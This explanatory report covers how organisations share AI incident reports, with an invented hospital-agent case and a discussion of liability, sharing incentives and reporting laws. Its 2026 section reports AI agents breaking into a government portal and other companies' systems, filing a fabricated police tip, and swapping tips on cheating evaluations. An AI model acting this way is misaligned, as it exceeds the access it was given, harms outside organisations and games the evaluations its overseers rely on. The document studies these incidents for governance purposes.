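# Protecting sensitive information when organisations share AI incident reports

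## What an AI incident report contains and who collects it

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to harm. An incident report describes one such event, including what the system did, whom it hurt and, if the reporter knows, why. Companies that build or use AI write these reports for themselves, and some share them with other companies, a regulator or a public archive so that others can avoid the same failure. Sharing them is difficult because a report detailed enough for engineers to learn from will often contain patients' names, a company's designs, a flaw that nobody has repaired yet, or statements that could be used against the company in court.

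The definition above condenses the one in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy. The OECD's definition covers injury and harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights and of the laws that protect them, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, use a wider definition for the public archive they edit, accepting alleged harm and near misses as well as proven harm.

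A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Because almost anything could have caused harm, the editors count an event only if it could readily have ended in harm and something outside the system stopped it. It is a near miss if a worker has to cut the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, because the safeguard worked. The OECD puts unrealised harm in a separate, broader class, the "AI hazard", which covers any event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat how far a risk must have materialised as one of the basic choices in designing a reporting system.

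Company A, an invented developer, shows how the terms apply. It belongs to a shared incident platform with seven other developers. It sells hospitals a scheduling agent, which is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human guidance. The company's agent has lasting memory, so it keeps notes from one task and uses them in the next. Starting on 2 March 2026, the agent sends 212 patients' appointment details to the wrong recipients. The company notices after 19 days. One of its engineers had written a memo warning of the fault seven weeks before the first wrong message.

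This is an incident under either definition. If the hospital's own mail filter had happened to stop every message, it would be a near miss under the editors' rule. The editors would probably leave it out if the agent's built-in recipient check had stopped the messages instead.

### Sharing is different from reporting

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous, from incident reporting, which starts with a specific event. In information sharing, companies, researchers and governments exchange knowledge for learning and prevention. In incident reporting, a company notifies an authority within a set period, usually because the law requires it, and the purpose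 is oversight.

Company A might well do both. It could send an authority a short notice within days, giving the date, the hospital and the 212 patients. Months later, it could explain to the other seven developers how an agent's memory comes to mix up people's contact details. The authority mainly needs to know who was involved and how many people were affected. The other developers need to know how the error happens, which Company A can explain without those details.

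Policy proposals differ on whether companies should have to report near misses. The Frontier Model Forum favours mostly voluntary sharing, arguing that broad legal triggers bury serious cases under trivial ones and make companies wary of passing on early warnings. Its members would bear any wider duty, so they have an interest in the answer. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 proposal by Dixon and Frase that would require companies to report near misses too. Neither side can point to much experience, since Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted near-miss system for AI. A practical problem with relying on goodwill alone is that a near miss leaves no victim to complain, so if the company keeps quiet, probably nobody else will hear of it.

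### Three kinds of collector

**Public databases** work from news stories and submissions. Anyone can submit to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review each submission. The database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). In this database, a report is a source document, such as a news article, and several can concern one event. Event numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

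The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. Language models sift about 1,000 AI-related news events a day for incidents and hazards, and the OECD now lists about 19,470 of them. Its total is larger partly because it includes hazards and partly because the process is automated, so the two figures don't measure the same thing. A third collection, described in the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI and now gathers both incidents and controversies for the public.

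These databases can show that harm occurred, and often who built the system and who used it, but they seldom show more. Company A's failure would appear in them only if a patient, the hospital or an official spoke publicly. The entry in the AI Incident Database would then be a paragraph of about 500 characters, with tags for the developer, the hospital, the patients and the system. It would have no activity log, and no memo unless someone leaked it. Atherton and McGregor warn that harms inside private organisations are likely to be under-represented and English-language stories over-represented.

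**Closed exchanges** pass information among members. Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's companies have had an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as model tampering and voice cloning, according to the Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*.

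Members of an exchange can learn technical details that no journalist would obtain, but they get nothing from companies outside it and little about ordinary malfunctions. The Forum's examples of weaknesses include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and poisoned data. A scheduling agent that mixes up entries in its address book barely fits that category. Outsiders also have little means of judging the exchange's results. The Forum wrote in its May brief that the first year had led to concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it described none of them.

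**Authorities that receive reports by law** do not depend on companies' willingness to report, and they can ask for more information. In the European Commission's template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, companies give a likely cause at the start and the root cause in a final report. However, the legal duties cover only incidents that meet a threshold. California's duty covers deaths and injuries that follow from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and certain kinds of deception by a model against its developer. It does not cover a batch of misdirected appointment notices. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so the same event might qualify there if the reporting duty applied to the agent.

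No reporting channel works well alone. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) looked at healthcare, where voluntary reporting missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They recommended combining mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Even a combined system would struggle to obtain the best material, which is in companies' own files. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) observes that companies have the engineers and the context to understand causes, and that many collect "incident analogues", such as complaints and bug reports, without calling them incidents.

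### What a detailed report on an agent holds

Four kinds of sensitive material turn up in such files.

- *Personal data* is information about people whom a reader could identify. For Company A that means hospital staff and the engineer as well as the patients.
- *Trade secrets* are facts that have value because competitors lack them.
- *Exploitable weaknesses* are details that would help someone trigger the same failure on purpose.
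- *Evidence of liability* is anything that helps a court or regulator conclude that the company caused the harm, knew of the danger or reacted too slowly.

The different kinds of information in an incident report stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A security weakness loses most of its danger once every affected system has been repaired, and trade secrets become less sensitive as products change. A patient's visit to a cancer clinic stays private for life, and a memo can do damage for as long as anyone can still sue.

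Designers of reporting forms have made less provision for liability than for the other kinds of sensitive information. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) reduced 88 candidate criteria to 29, seven of them mandatory. The framework is meant to help countries exchange information "without prejudice to privacy, intellectual property, or security laws", a phrase that does not mention liability.

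*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) has the fullest list for agents, a table of 17 elements based on input from 23 experts. It starts from the premise that an older AI system may fail in a single step, from one input to one output, whereas an agent fails over a sequence of steps, so an investigator needs to see the whole sequence.

**Messages and reasoning text.** The table begins with every message between the agent and the user, and all the text the model generates while working out what to do. An analyst can use these to tell whether an instruction was bad or the agent misread a good one. Both are full of personal data because the agent repeats whatever it is working on. Reasoning text can also show a competitor how the product approaches its task. If Company A's agent had remarked that an address looked wrong and then used it anyway, the remark would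 be evidence of liability.

**Memory.** Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of all data the agent read and every change it wrote. If the agent can write to its own memory, they want the full contents, since a version number would not capture them. They added memory to the earlier scheme in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) because an attacker may tamper with memory. In Company A's case, the fault lies in the memory, which also holds patients' contact details.

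**Tool use.** An agent acts through tools, such as a program that sends email. The table lists the tools available to the agent separately from those it used, with the exact inputs and responses. An analyst can then tell whether a tool was broken, the agent chose the wrong tool, or the input was wrong. In Company A's case, the email program worked but was given the wrong address. This group of elements also includes the chain of people and agents that delegated the task, and the authentication tokens, which are digital keys that prove a program is authorised to act. A token that still works is a weakness because anyone who reads the report could use it.

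Information about **system design** includes the agent's component models, the protocols that coordinate them, the boundaries between trusted and untrusted parts, and how much autonomy the agent had officially and in practice. These details could help competitors copy the system and attackers plan attacks. To reduce this risk, Ezell and colleagues suggest that the report give the exact model version and harmless settings, while the developer keeps training details and similar documents for investigators who ask.

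**Cause, harm and earlier warnings.** The 17 elements include none of these, which makes sense because Pustozerova and colleagues wrote them for attacks on AI systems. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, separates such attacks from harm caused by misuse or malfunction. Company A had a malfunction, and the template of Sidhu and colleagues covers most of what is missing. It includes suspected causes, from faulty data to gaps in governance, and the numbers of users and non-users affected, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. It also has a field for known limitations, which is the closest match for the engineer's memo. Personal data matters less in these parts, which can be quite short. The danger is liability, especially from the earlier warning, because it shows what the company knew before anyone was harmed.

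Pustozerova and colleagues stress that a company need not disclose everything it logs. They describe an attacker who targets a system only because the law will then force its owner to publish details. They leave open, as a research question, how much of the logged evidence a report should include and in how much detail.

### Company A's twelve fields

Suppose that Company A fills in a form with twelve fields. All the entries are invented.

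| Field | Company A's entry | Why an analyst wants it | Whom its release could hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | First wrong message on 2 March 2026 | To match the failure with software updates and with similar events elsewhere | Company A and the hospital, if a reader matches it with a news story |
| Developer | Company A | To see whether one maker's products fail repeatedly | Company A, through lost customers and lawsuits |
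| Client | One regional hospital | To understand the setting and ask for the client's own records | The hospital, which may face claims; patients, whom it makes easier to find |
| Sector | Healthcare | To compare failures within and across sectors | Company A, if few of the eight developers serve hospitals |
| Model version | Scheduler 4.2 | To find out who else runs the faulty software | Other clients, until they have a repair; Company A, whose product name gives it away |
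| Activity log | All messages, memory changes and tool use over 19 days | To reconstruct the failure step by step | The 212 patients and the hospital's staff; Company A, whose design it reveals |
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the agent | To check whether the instructions invited the error | Company A, if rivals copy it; clients, if attackers learn to get round it |
| Alert threshold | Alarm at more than 25 messages a day to addresses not on the patient's file | To explain why no alarm sounded | Clients, since an attacker could stay below 25; Company A, if a court finds the setting lax |
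| Cause | Memory carried contact details from one patient's booking into another's | To let other developers test their own agents | Users of any agent with the same flaw; Company A in court |
| People affected | 212 | To judge severity and set priorities | Company A, as a basis for damages; an exact figure also helps readers identify the case |
| Days to detection | 19 | To compare how well companies monitor their products | Company A, as evidence of slow monitoring |
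| Earlier warning | Engineer's memo of 12 January 2026 | To learn whether the company lacked knowledge or failed to act on it | Company A, as evidence that it knew; the engineer, whom colleagues may blame |

Some entries are more useful when read together. The 212 messages were spread over 19 days, or about eleven a day, well below the alarm threshold of 25. An analyst who knew only that the messages continued for 19 days would conclude that monitoring was poor, but knowing the threshold as well would let the analyst say what to change. Company A is not the only organisation with poor alarms. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and colleagues (2025) on generative AI cloud services, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

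Removing Company A's name from the form would protect some of these fields far more than others. The nineteen days to detection would not embarrass anyone if readers could not tell whose product it was. But an attacker who found out which hospitals use the agent could still exploit the alert threshold, and the activity log would still contain information about patients.

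## Why companies keep incident reports to themselves

Once Company A has traced its fault, it knows that an agent's memory can carry one person's contact details into another person's booking, at a rate too low to set off a daily alarm. The other seven developers on the platform would like to know this too. But Company A already has the information, so it gains nothing by sharing it, and doing so could hurt the company in several ways.

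### Evidence for a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, discovery is the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents. If some of the 212 patients sued Company A, their lawyers could ask for the engineer's memo of 12 January whether or not the company had shared anything. But the memo only warns of a fault. In a report for other engineers, Company A would connect that warning to the wrong messages, explain why no alarm sounded and describe what it could have done sooner. The patients' lawyers could demand this report too, unless it was covered by legal privilege (a rule that keeps certain documents out of court proceedings). It would give them much of what they would otherwise have to work out themselves, probably with paid experts.

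*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the same conflict in general terms. To prevent the next failure, an engineer needs to know what broke, when the company found out and what its staff knew at the time, and a plaintiff or prosecutor needs the same facts.

Sharing can also create a legal problem for the companies that receive the report, because they can no longer say they didn't know about the fault. If Company B reads Company A's report, changes nothing, and its own AI agent later sends patients' details to strangers, those patients can use the report against Company B.

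### Help to competitors and loss of reputation

A report can give competitors parts of a product's design, such as Company A's system prompt. It can also give them what Company A learned from the incident. If Company A's engineers spent three weeks finding the fault in the memory, a rival with the same fault could repair it in an afternoon. Insurers and heads of corporate security discussed this problem for cyberattacks in the Cyber Incident Data and Analysis Working Group's *Enhancing Resilience Through Cyber Incident Data Sharing and Analysis* (2015). They expected companies to want to keep incident data in house, as they were used to doing, and to object to spending staff time on reports if their competitors did not.

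The harm to reputation is more direct, since a rival's salespeople could show the report to every hospital choosing between the two products. Even honest readers can draw the wrong conclusion from the number of reports. If one developer has reported ten incidents in ten million tasks and another has reported two in 100,000, the second developer's rate is twenty times higher, but anyone who sees only the number of reports will think the first is worse.

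McGregor, the founder of the AI Incident Database, contrasted this with aviation in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). He argued that customers trust aviation far more because the government records accidents and knows how safe flying is per mile. Without such statistics for AI, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm that the least responsible one causes. Careful companies therefore lose out when the whole industry keeps its incidents secret, but none can produce the statistics alone, and the first to publish its failures looks worse than the rest.

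### Weaknesses that nobody has repaired

Suppose forty hospitals use the same version of Company A's agent and the repair takes six weeks to reach them all. During those weeks, an attacker who had read the report and found a way to misdirect the agent could take up to 25 messages a day from each hospital still waiting for the repair, without triggering the alarm.

A shared platform adds to the danger by keeping details of many companies' unrepaired weaknesses in one place. The working group wanted contributors to know who would see their data, whether the platform would encrypt it and whether they could delete it later. It also warned that after a large attack, readers might recognise the contributing company from the method of attack alone. These concerns justify keeping a report from most readers until the repair is complete, but they don't justify staying silent afterwards.

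### New duties to report

Companies may also fear that a voluntary report will be treated as an admission that they were required to file a compulsory one. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) states that California gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours from discovery if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A company that describes an event to an exchange creates dated proof that it had discovered the event by then. If a regulator later decides that the event met the legal definition, the company's own report is evidence that it missed the deadline.

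This worry is reasonable because the definitions are unclear. Fischer and Presta note that the EU's definition of a serious incident arguably does not cover a break-in by an AI agent if it injures nobody and damages no critical infrastructure. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches do count, but its guidance is not binding.

A report can also lead an authority to ask for more. After OpenAI told the EU's AI Office that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began looking into the incident. In the United States, Rep. Casar's office (2026) criticised OpenAI in a letter of 2 September for withholding its logs, and used the answers OpenAI had given as evidence of "significant security errors". The working group had expected companies to worry about such consequences. It thought participants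 would probably insist that the federal government not own, run or control the repository, because some of the data might have regulatory implications.

Anthropic's experience in October 2026 may strengthen the fear. According to Hoefer, the company told the US government that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to practise on a copy of a form. The White House's AI task force then said that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. A cautious company could conclude that reporting one incident voluntarily leads to a duty to report later ones, though the task force may have been planning to demand this anyway.

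### What companies did in 2026

Three cases from 2026 have enough dates to show how long companies took to notice an incident and how long they then took to tell anyone.

| Company and incident | Date of incident | Company knew | Affected organisation told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare statistics portal | 19 June (Australian time) | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
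| Google, three companies' systems | May | By late July | No date published | 18 September |
| Anthropic, false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |

OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in parts of the state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal for data on health spending (Gibson, 2026, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs, and the company e-mailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives these dates, based on documents that a minister released to parliament.

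OpenAI took up to 54 days to detect the break-in and at least another 29 to report it. Its e-mail reporting the break-in went unread for about 35 hours because OpenAI had sent it to an inbox for tips from the public. The government was also responsible for some of the delay, because news of the break-in took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

The 29 days also show the limits of the argument about unrepaired weaknesses. The model had found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without a password. If OpenAI had published that in August, anyone could have tried it. But only the server's owner, the government agency Services Australia, could repair it. The agency didn't know about the flaw until about a month after OpenAI did, and its staff confirmed it only on 15 September.

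Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by the outside evaluator Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson told Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, that in late July the evaluator notified the laboratories involved. Google said that it had contacted the three companies, but Sabin doesn't give a date, so it is unclear how long they waited. The public learned of the incidents about seven or eight weeks after Irregular's notice. Fischer and Presta point out that Google confirmed them only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

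**Anthropic** took 72 days to detect its incident and another nine to tell the police. Its Claude Haiku 4.5 model was making up and carrying out example tasks on random web pages when it sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police's website for unsolved murders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the police system marked the tip as spam and investigators never received it. The police complained of an unacceptable "two-month delay in detecting and reporting".

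Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, testified to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he said the company would have told the government of any breach "within a matter of days or sooner". When he testified, Anthropic had known about the false tip for eight days, and it told the police the next day.

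The two kinds of delay need different remedies. If a legal deadline of 15 days from discovery had applied, it would have cut OpenAI's 29 days roughly in half. It would not have affected Anthropic's 72 days, which only better monitoring could have shortened.

These dates don't show why the companies waited, but OpenAI has given its own explanation for the Australian case. Fischer and Presta report that the company admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information". A slow investigation is a different problem from fear of lawsuits, and nothing in the published record shows that fear of lawsuits played a part. Google and Anthropic may have had similarly ordinary reasons for waiting.

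In another case, OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board to swap tips on cheating in evaluations. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about it, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, which does not fully address an allegation about executives. The company also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such events. Even if the employees are right, their account does not establish what the executives feared.

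### Why no shared system has appeared

When McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, he expected companies and governments to build their own collections and connect them. In his June 2026 essay, he concedes that this federated system has not appeared as he had hoped, and he blames liability law. In tort law, which covers claims for damages between private parties, a plaintiff must show a harm. A catalogue of AI incidents is a list of harms, so a company that keeps one is gathering evidence that a plaintiff would need.

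McGregor thinks the risk is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while roughly 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. Courts are beginning to treat software as a product that can be defective, and he expects AI companies to face the same kind of claim.

Governments have long collected reports of security flaws, and companies tolerate this because everyone benefits when the flaws are fixed. Governments have held back from collecting reports of harm, which is politically harder because those reports could increase the liabilities of powerful companies. McGregor gives the example of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, whose authority to collect and distribute data on product hazards was hard to win and is still contested.

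He recommends that companies collect incidents internally and have their own lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to liability. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them as such, and widen the collection once they have the capacity. He sees a possible start in H.R. 9333, a bill introduced in Congress that June, which defines the kinds of incident and begins with voluntary reporting.

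Both recommendations are realistic, but neither would help the other seven developers learn from Company A. If the company followed the first, its lawyers would tell its engineers to separate patients' records in the agent's memory, but the company would not share the lesson. The second would not cover the case because nobody attacked the agent. McGregor's claim that liability matters more to companies than the other reasons is based on his own experience and on conversations with researchers and governments across six continents. He does not support it with a survey of companies.

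The working group of 2015 offers a useful comparison. The US Department of Homeland Security had convened it to plan a repository to which companies could send anonymised reports of cyber incidents. In December 2015 the repository was still a proposal, and the group's next task was to work out how a first version should be structured. Its members listed eight obstacles:

- keeping contributors anonymous
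- securing the data
- differences between cultures and regions
- commercial disadvantage
- companies' internal procedures
- doubts about the value of taking part
- getting enough of the right participants, on fair terms
- technical design

The group discusses liability under commercial disadvantage rather than as a separate obstacle, and it proposes legal protection from lawsuits as a remedy for three of the eight obstacles. The group and McGregor probably treat liability differently because they had different kinds of incident in mind. A company that reports a cyberattack is usually its victim, even if its customers may have claims against it, whereas Company A would be reporting harm that its own product caused.

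The group also noticed obstacles that McGregor leaves out. Several departments may have to approve a report before it can leave the company, and they are not used to releasing detailed information quickly. No company wants to be the first to contribute. Insurers could use the combined data to raise prices for a whole industry or to stop covering common incidents. Removing names would not protect a company from higher prices, since the whole industry would pay them. The group was discussing a repository that did not yet exist, so its expectations are weaker evidence than the behaviour of companies that had been offered a real one.

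The group worried that a few companies would contribute most of the data and then leave because they were giving more than they got. It proposed requiring a contribution to join.

### A model of eight companies

Simple arithmetic can show when that answer works. Suppose each of the eight developers has one report to share. A company loses 3 by sharing its report, through staff time and the risks described above, and each of the other seven gains 1 from reading it. Every shared report therefore brings the group a net gain of 7 − 3 = 4, even though it leaves the company that shares it worse off.

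| Company A's choice | If the other seven share | If nobody else shares |
|---|---|---|
| Open archive, share | 7 − 3 = 4 | −3 |
| Open archive, withhold | 7 | 0 |
| Members-only exchange, contribute | 7 − 3 = 4 | −3 |
| Members-only exchange, stay out | 0 | 0 |
| Members-only exchange with lawsuit risk, contribute | 7 − 9 = −2 | −9 |

In an open archive, Company A is better off by 3 if it withholds its report, whatever the others do. The same is true of every other company, so nobody shares and each ends up with 0, although each would have had 4 if all had shared. A company that reads the others' reports and contributes none is a free rider.

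A members-only exchange removes that option, because a company that contributes nothing reads nothing. If all eight companies join, each has a net gain of 4, compared with 0 for staying out. But members don't benefit while the exchange is small. With two members, each gains 1 and loses 3. With four, the gains and losses are equal, and members come out ahead only when there are at least five. This fits the working group's observation about reluctance to go first, and it suggests that a new exchange should sign up at least five of the eight before asking anyone for a report.

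If fear of lawsuits raises each company's loss from sharing from 3 to 9, membership is no longer worthwhile even if all eight companies join, because each gains 7 and loses 9. Stricter admission rules would not help, because there are no free riders left to exclude and reciprocity does not reduce liability. For membership to be worthwhile, the exchange would need more than ten members or a legal change that brought the loss below 7.

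The model's most serious omission is the public. If Company A's report led other developers to repair their agents, hospital patients would benefit, but the table leaves out this benefit. If it were worth 5, the report would be worth 12 in total, more than its cost of 9, but Company A would still lose by sharing it. Part of the cost is also a transfer, because the damages Company A pays go to patients as compensation. A law that protects Company A from lawsuits might therefore make sharing worthwhile at the expense of the people the agent harmed.

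In the model, all reports are also equally useful. In practice, a company can join by submitting a trivial report and keep the important one to itself. Company A could describe a calendar that showed the wrong time zone, collect seven reports in return and never mention the memory fault. If every company did this, they would all be members, but the exchange would contain little useful information. A company with no incidents would have nothing to submit, and neither would university researchers. The working group noticed the problem with researchers and suggested that members could admit some outsiders case by case.

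### Whether reporting makes lawsuits more likely

The model's result depends on how much liability adds to the cost, which is disputed. In December 2025 Bloomberg Government reported on a proposal by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, for a national database of AI incidents. Companies would have to report events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, and could choose to report near misses and operational failures. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, an American think tank, said that such reporting could lead to litigation, and that the proposal would then be unlikely to succeed.

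Caroline Jeanmarie of The Future Society argued that a well-designed system would reduce the risk. Companies that end up in court must show that they acted reasonably. A company that took part in industry-wide monitoring, learned from other companies' incidents and improved its product would have documents to prove it.

Thierer and Jeanmarie are partly addressing different questions, since he is concerned with whether anyone sues and she with what happens in court. Thierer's argument is strongest where victims do not yet know what happened to them. A patient whose appointment letter went to a stranger may not know, for example, whereas a family knows that a relative has died. If those patients heard about Company A's report, some might sue who otherwise would not. If privacy law requires the hospital to tell them anyway, the report affects the number of lawsuits less and matters mainly as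 evidence.

His argument is weaker for near misses. As McGregor observes, a claim for damages requires a harm, so a report that the hospital's mail filter had stopped every message would not give anyone a claim. But if Company A left the fault in place and the next batch of messages got through, the report could still hurt the company, because it would prove that the company knew about the fault.

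If Company A had repaired the fault at once, the same report would help its defence, as Jeanmarie says. But her argument depends on the company acting on what it learns. Company B, which read about the memory fault and did nothing, would have been safer in court if it had never joined the exchange. Her argument is also weak for the first company to report, because nothing Company A does after March can show that it acted reasonably in January, when it had its engineer's memo and no patient had yet been harmed. And if a court asks whether the product was defective, evidence that the company was careful may not be enough.

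Neither of them cited a case or a figure in the article, and the events of 2026 do not settle the matter. ABC News reports that OpenAI faced a lawsuit after the Hugging Face incident. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the Australian government's inquiry was to consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. Legal trouble can follow when an incident becomes known, but nobody can observe how the same companies would have fared if they had said nothing and someone else had exposed them. Ben Colman, who runs a company that detects deepfakes, told Bloomberg Government that cybersecurity problems tend to become public eventually. A company that expects this should compare the risk of reporting now with the risk of being found out later, when its silence will also count against it.

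Jeanmarie's argument is probably stronger for a near miss that the company has already fixed, and Thierer's for harm that followed an ignored warning. A voluntary exchange is therefore likely to receive plenty of reports about fixed near misses and very few like Company A's.

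## Which legal protections apply to a report

Suppose Company A sends its report to a state agency that promises to keep it confidential. A journalist asks the agency for a copy, and the agency refuses. If the patients' lawyers then demand the company's own copy, a judge can still order the company to hand it over, because the agency's promise covers only the agency's files.

"Confidential" can mean several things in law. Five protections matter for incident reports, and they deal with different fears.

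| Protection | What it does | Fear it answers | What can still happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exemption from public-records requests | Lets an agency refuse anyone who asks for the report | Bad publicity, help to competitors, attacks on unrepaired weaknesses | The agency releases the report by choice, or a court orders the company to produce its copy |
| Duty of secrecy on officials | Forbids officials to pass the report to outsiders | The same fears, with less left to the agency's choice | Officials use the report against the company |
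| Privilege in court | Keeps the report out of discovery and out of evidence | Lawsuits built on the report | Plaintiffs prove the same facts from other records |
| Limit on regulators' use | Stops an agency from basing a fine or an order on the report | A voluntary report that becomes an admission | The agency finds other evidence, or victims sue |
| Immunity from penalty | Stops an agency from punishing the conduct that the company reported | Fines | Victims sue, or customers leave |

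A limit on use is weaker than an immunity. It would stop a privacy regulator from citing Company A's report, but the regulator could still fine the company after finding the same facts in the agent's logs. An immunity would prevent a fine for those facts, however the regulator learned of them.

Companies already use one form of privilege, which covers confidential advice from lawyers and papers prepared for a lawsuit. It protects communications rather than facts, and it is easy to lose. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One, an American bank, to give the plaintiffs in a lawsuit over a data breach an outside firm's report on the breach. The bank had commissioned the report through its lawyers, but the court thought the bank would have wanted much the same report anyway for business reasons. Company A would have an even weaker claim to privilege if it had sent its lawyers'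 report to seven competitors.

### Reporting laws in three states and the EU

Three American states have passed reporting laws for developers of the most advanced models: the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025); the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the reporting section of the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

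Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires reports on high-risk systems, a legal category that includes tools for emergency triage, and Article 78 contains the secrecy rule. Article 55 puts a separate duty on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out how companies that sign it will meet that duty.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU Code of Practice |
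|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Essentially the same | Essentially the same | Serious incident with a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a powerful general-purpose model |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
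| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some developers | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Secrecy rule | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Exempt from public-records law | Officials' duty under Article 78 | Officials' duty under Article 78 |
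| Onward sharing | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | Other government bodies | Legislature, governor, federal government, state agencies | European Commission, rights bodies, some foreign regulators | Other authorities, some foreign regulators |
| Required summary | Anonymised annual report from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised annual report from 1 January 2028 | Anonymised annual report by 1 January 2029 | None in either article | None for incidents |
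| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Main high-risk rules start December 2027 | Article 55 duty in force |

As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three state duties in force. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* give the later start dates for New York and Illinois.

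It is less clear when the reporting duty in Article 73 starts. The EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for those in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. On a literal reading, the duty began in August 2026 as planned. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are among those postponed, so it is hard to see whom the duty could bind before they apply. The guidance on reporting serious incidents doesn't settle the matter, since Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft.

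The American and European rules also require very different amounts of information. California's reporting form has four parts: the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York and Illinois use the same four. A company could provide this information without revealing much about its product.

The Code lists nine items for signatories to report, including the chain of events, the inputs and outputs that led to the harm, a root cause analysis and any related pattern of near misses. A signatory sends the first seven in its initial report, updates them at least every four weeks, and files a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The European file would therefore contain most of what Company A's engineers know about the incident, so the secrecy rule matters more there.

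### How far the secrecy rules reach

The reporting sections of the three states' laws do not make a report privileged in court, limit how a regulator may use it or waive any penalty. The California and Illinois acts state that they leave existing rights and remedies intact. The Illinois act rules out private lawsuits for breaches of the act, so a victim could not sue a developer for filing a report late but could still sue over the harm.

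These laws do not address the fear that a report will be used as an admission against the developer that files it. Illinois developers must send their reports to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for penalties under the act. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general where appropriate.

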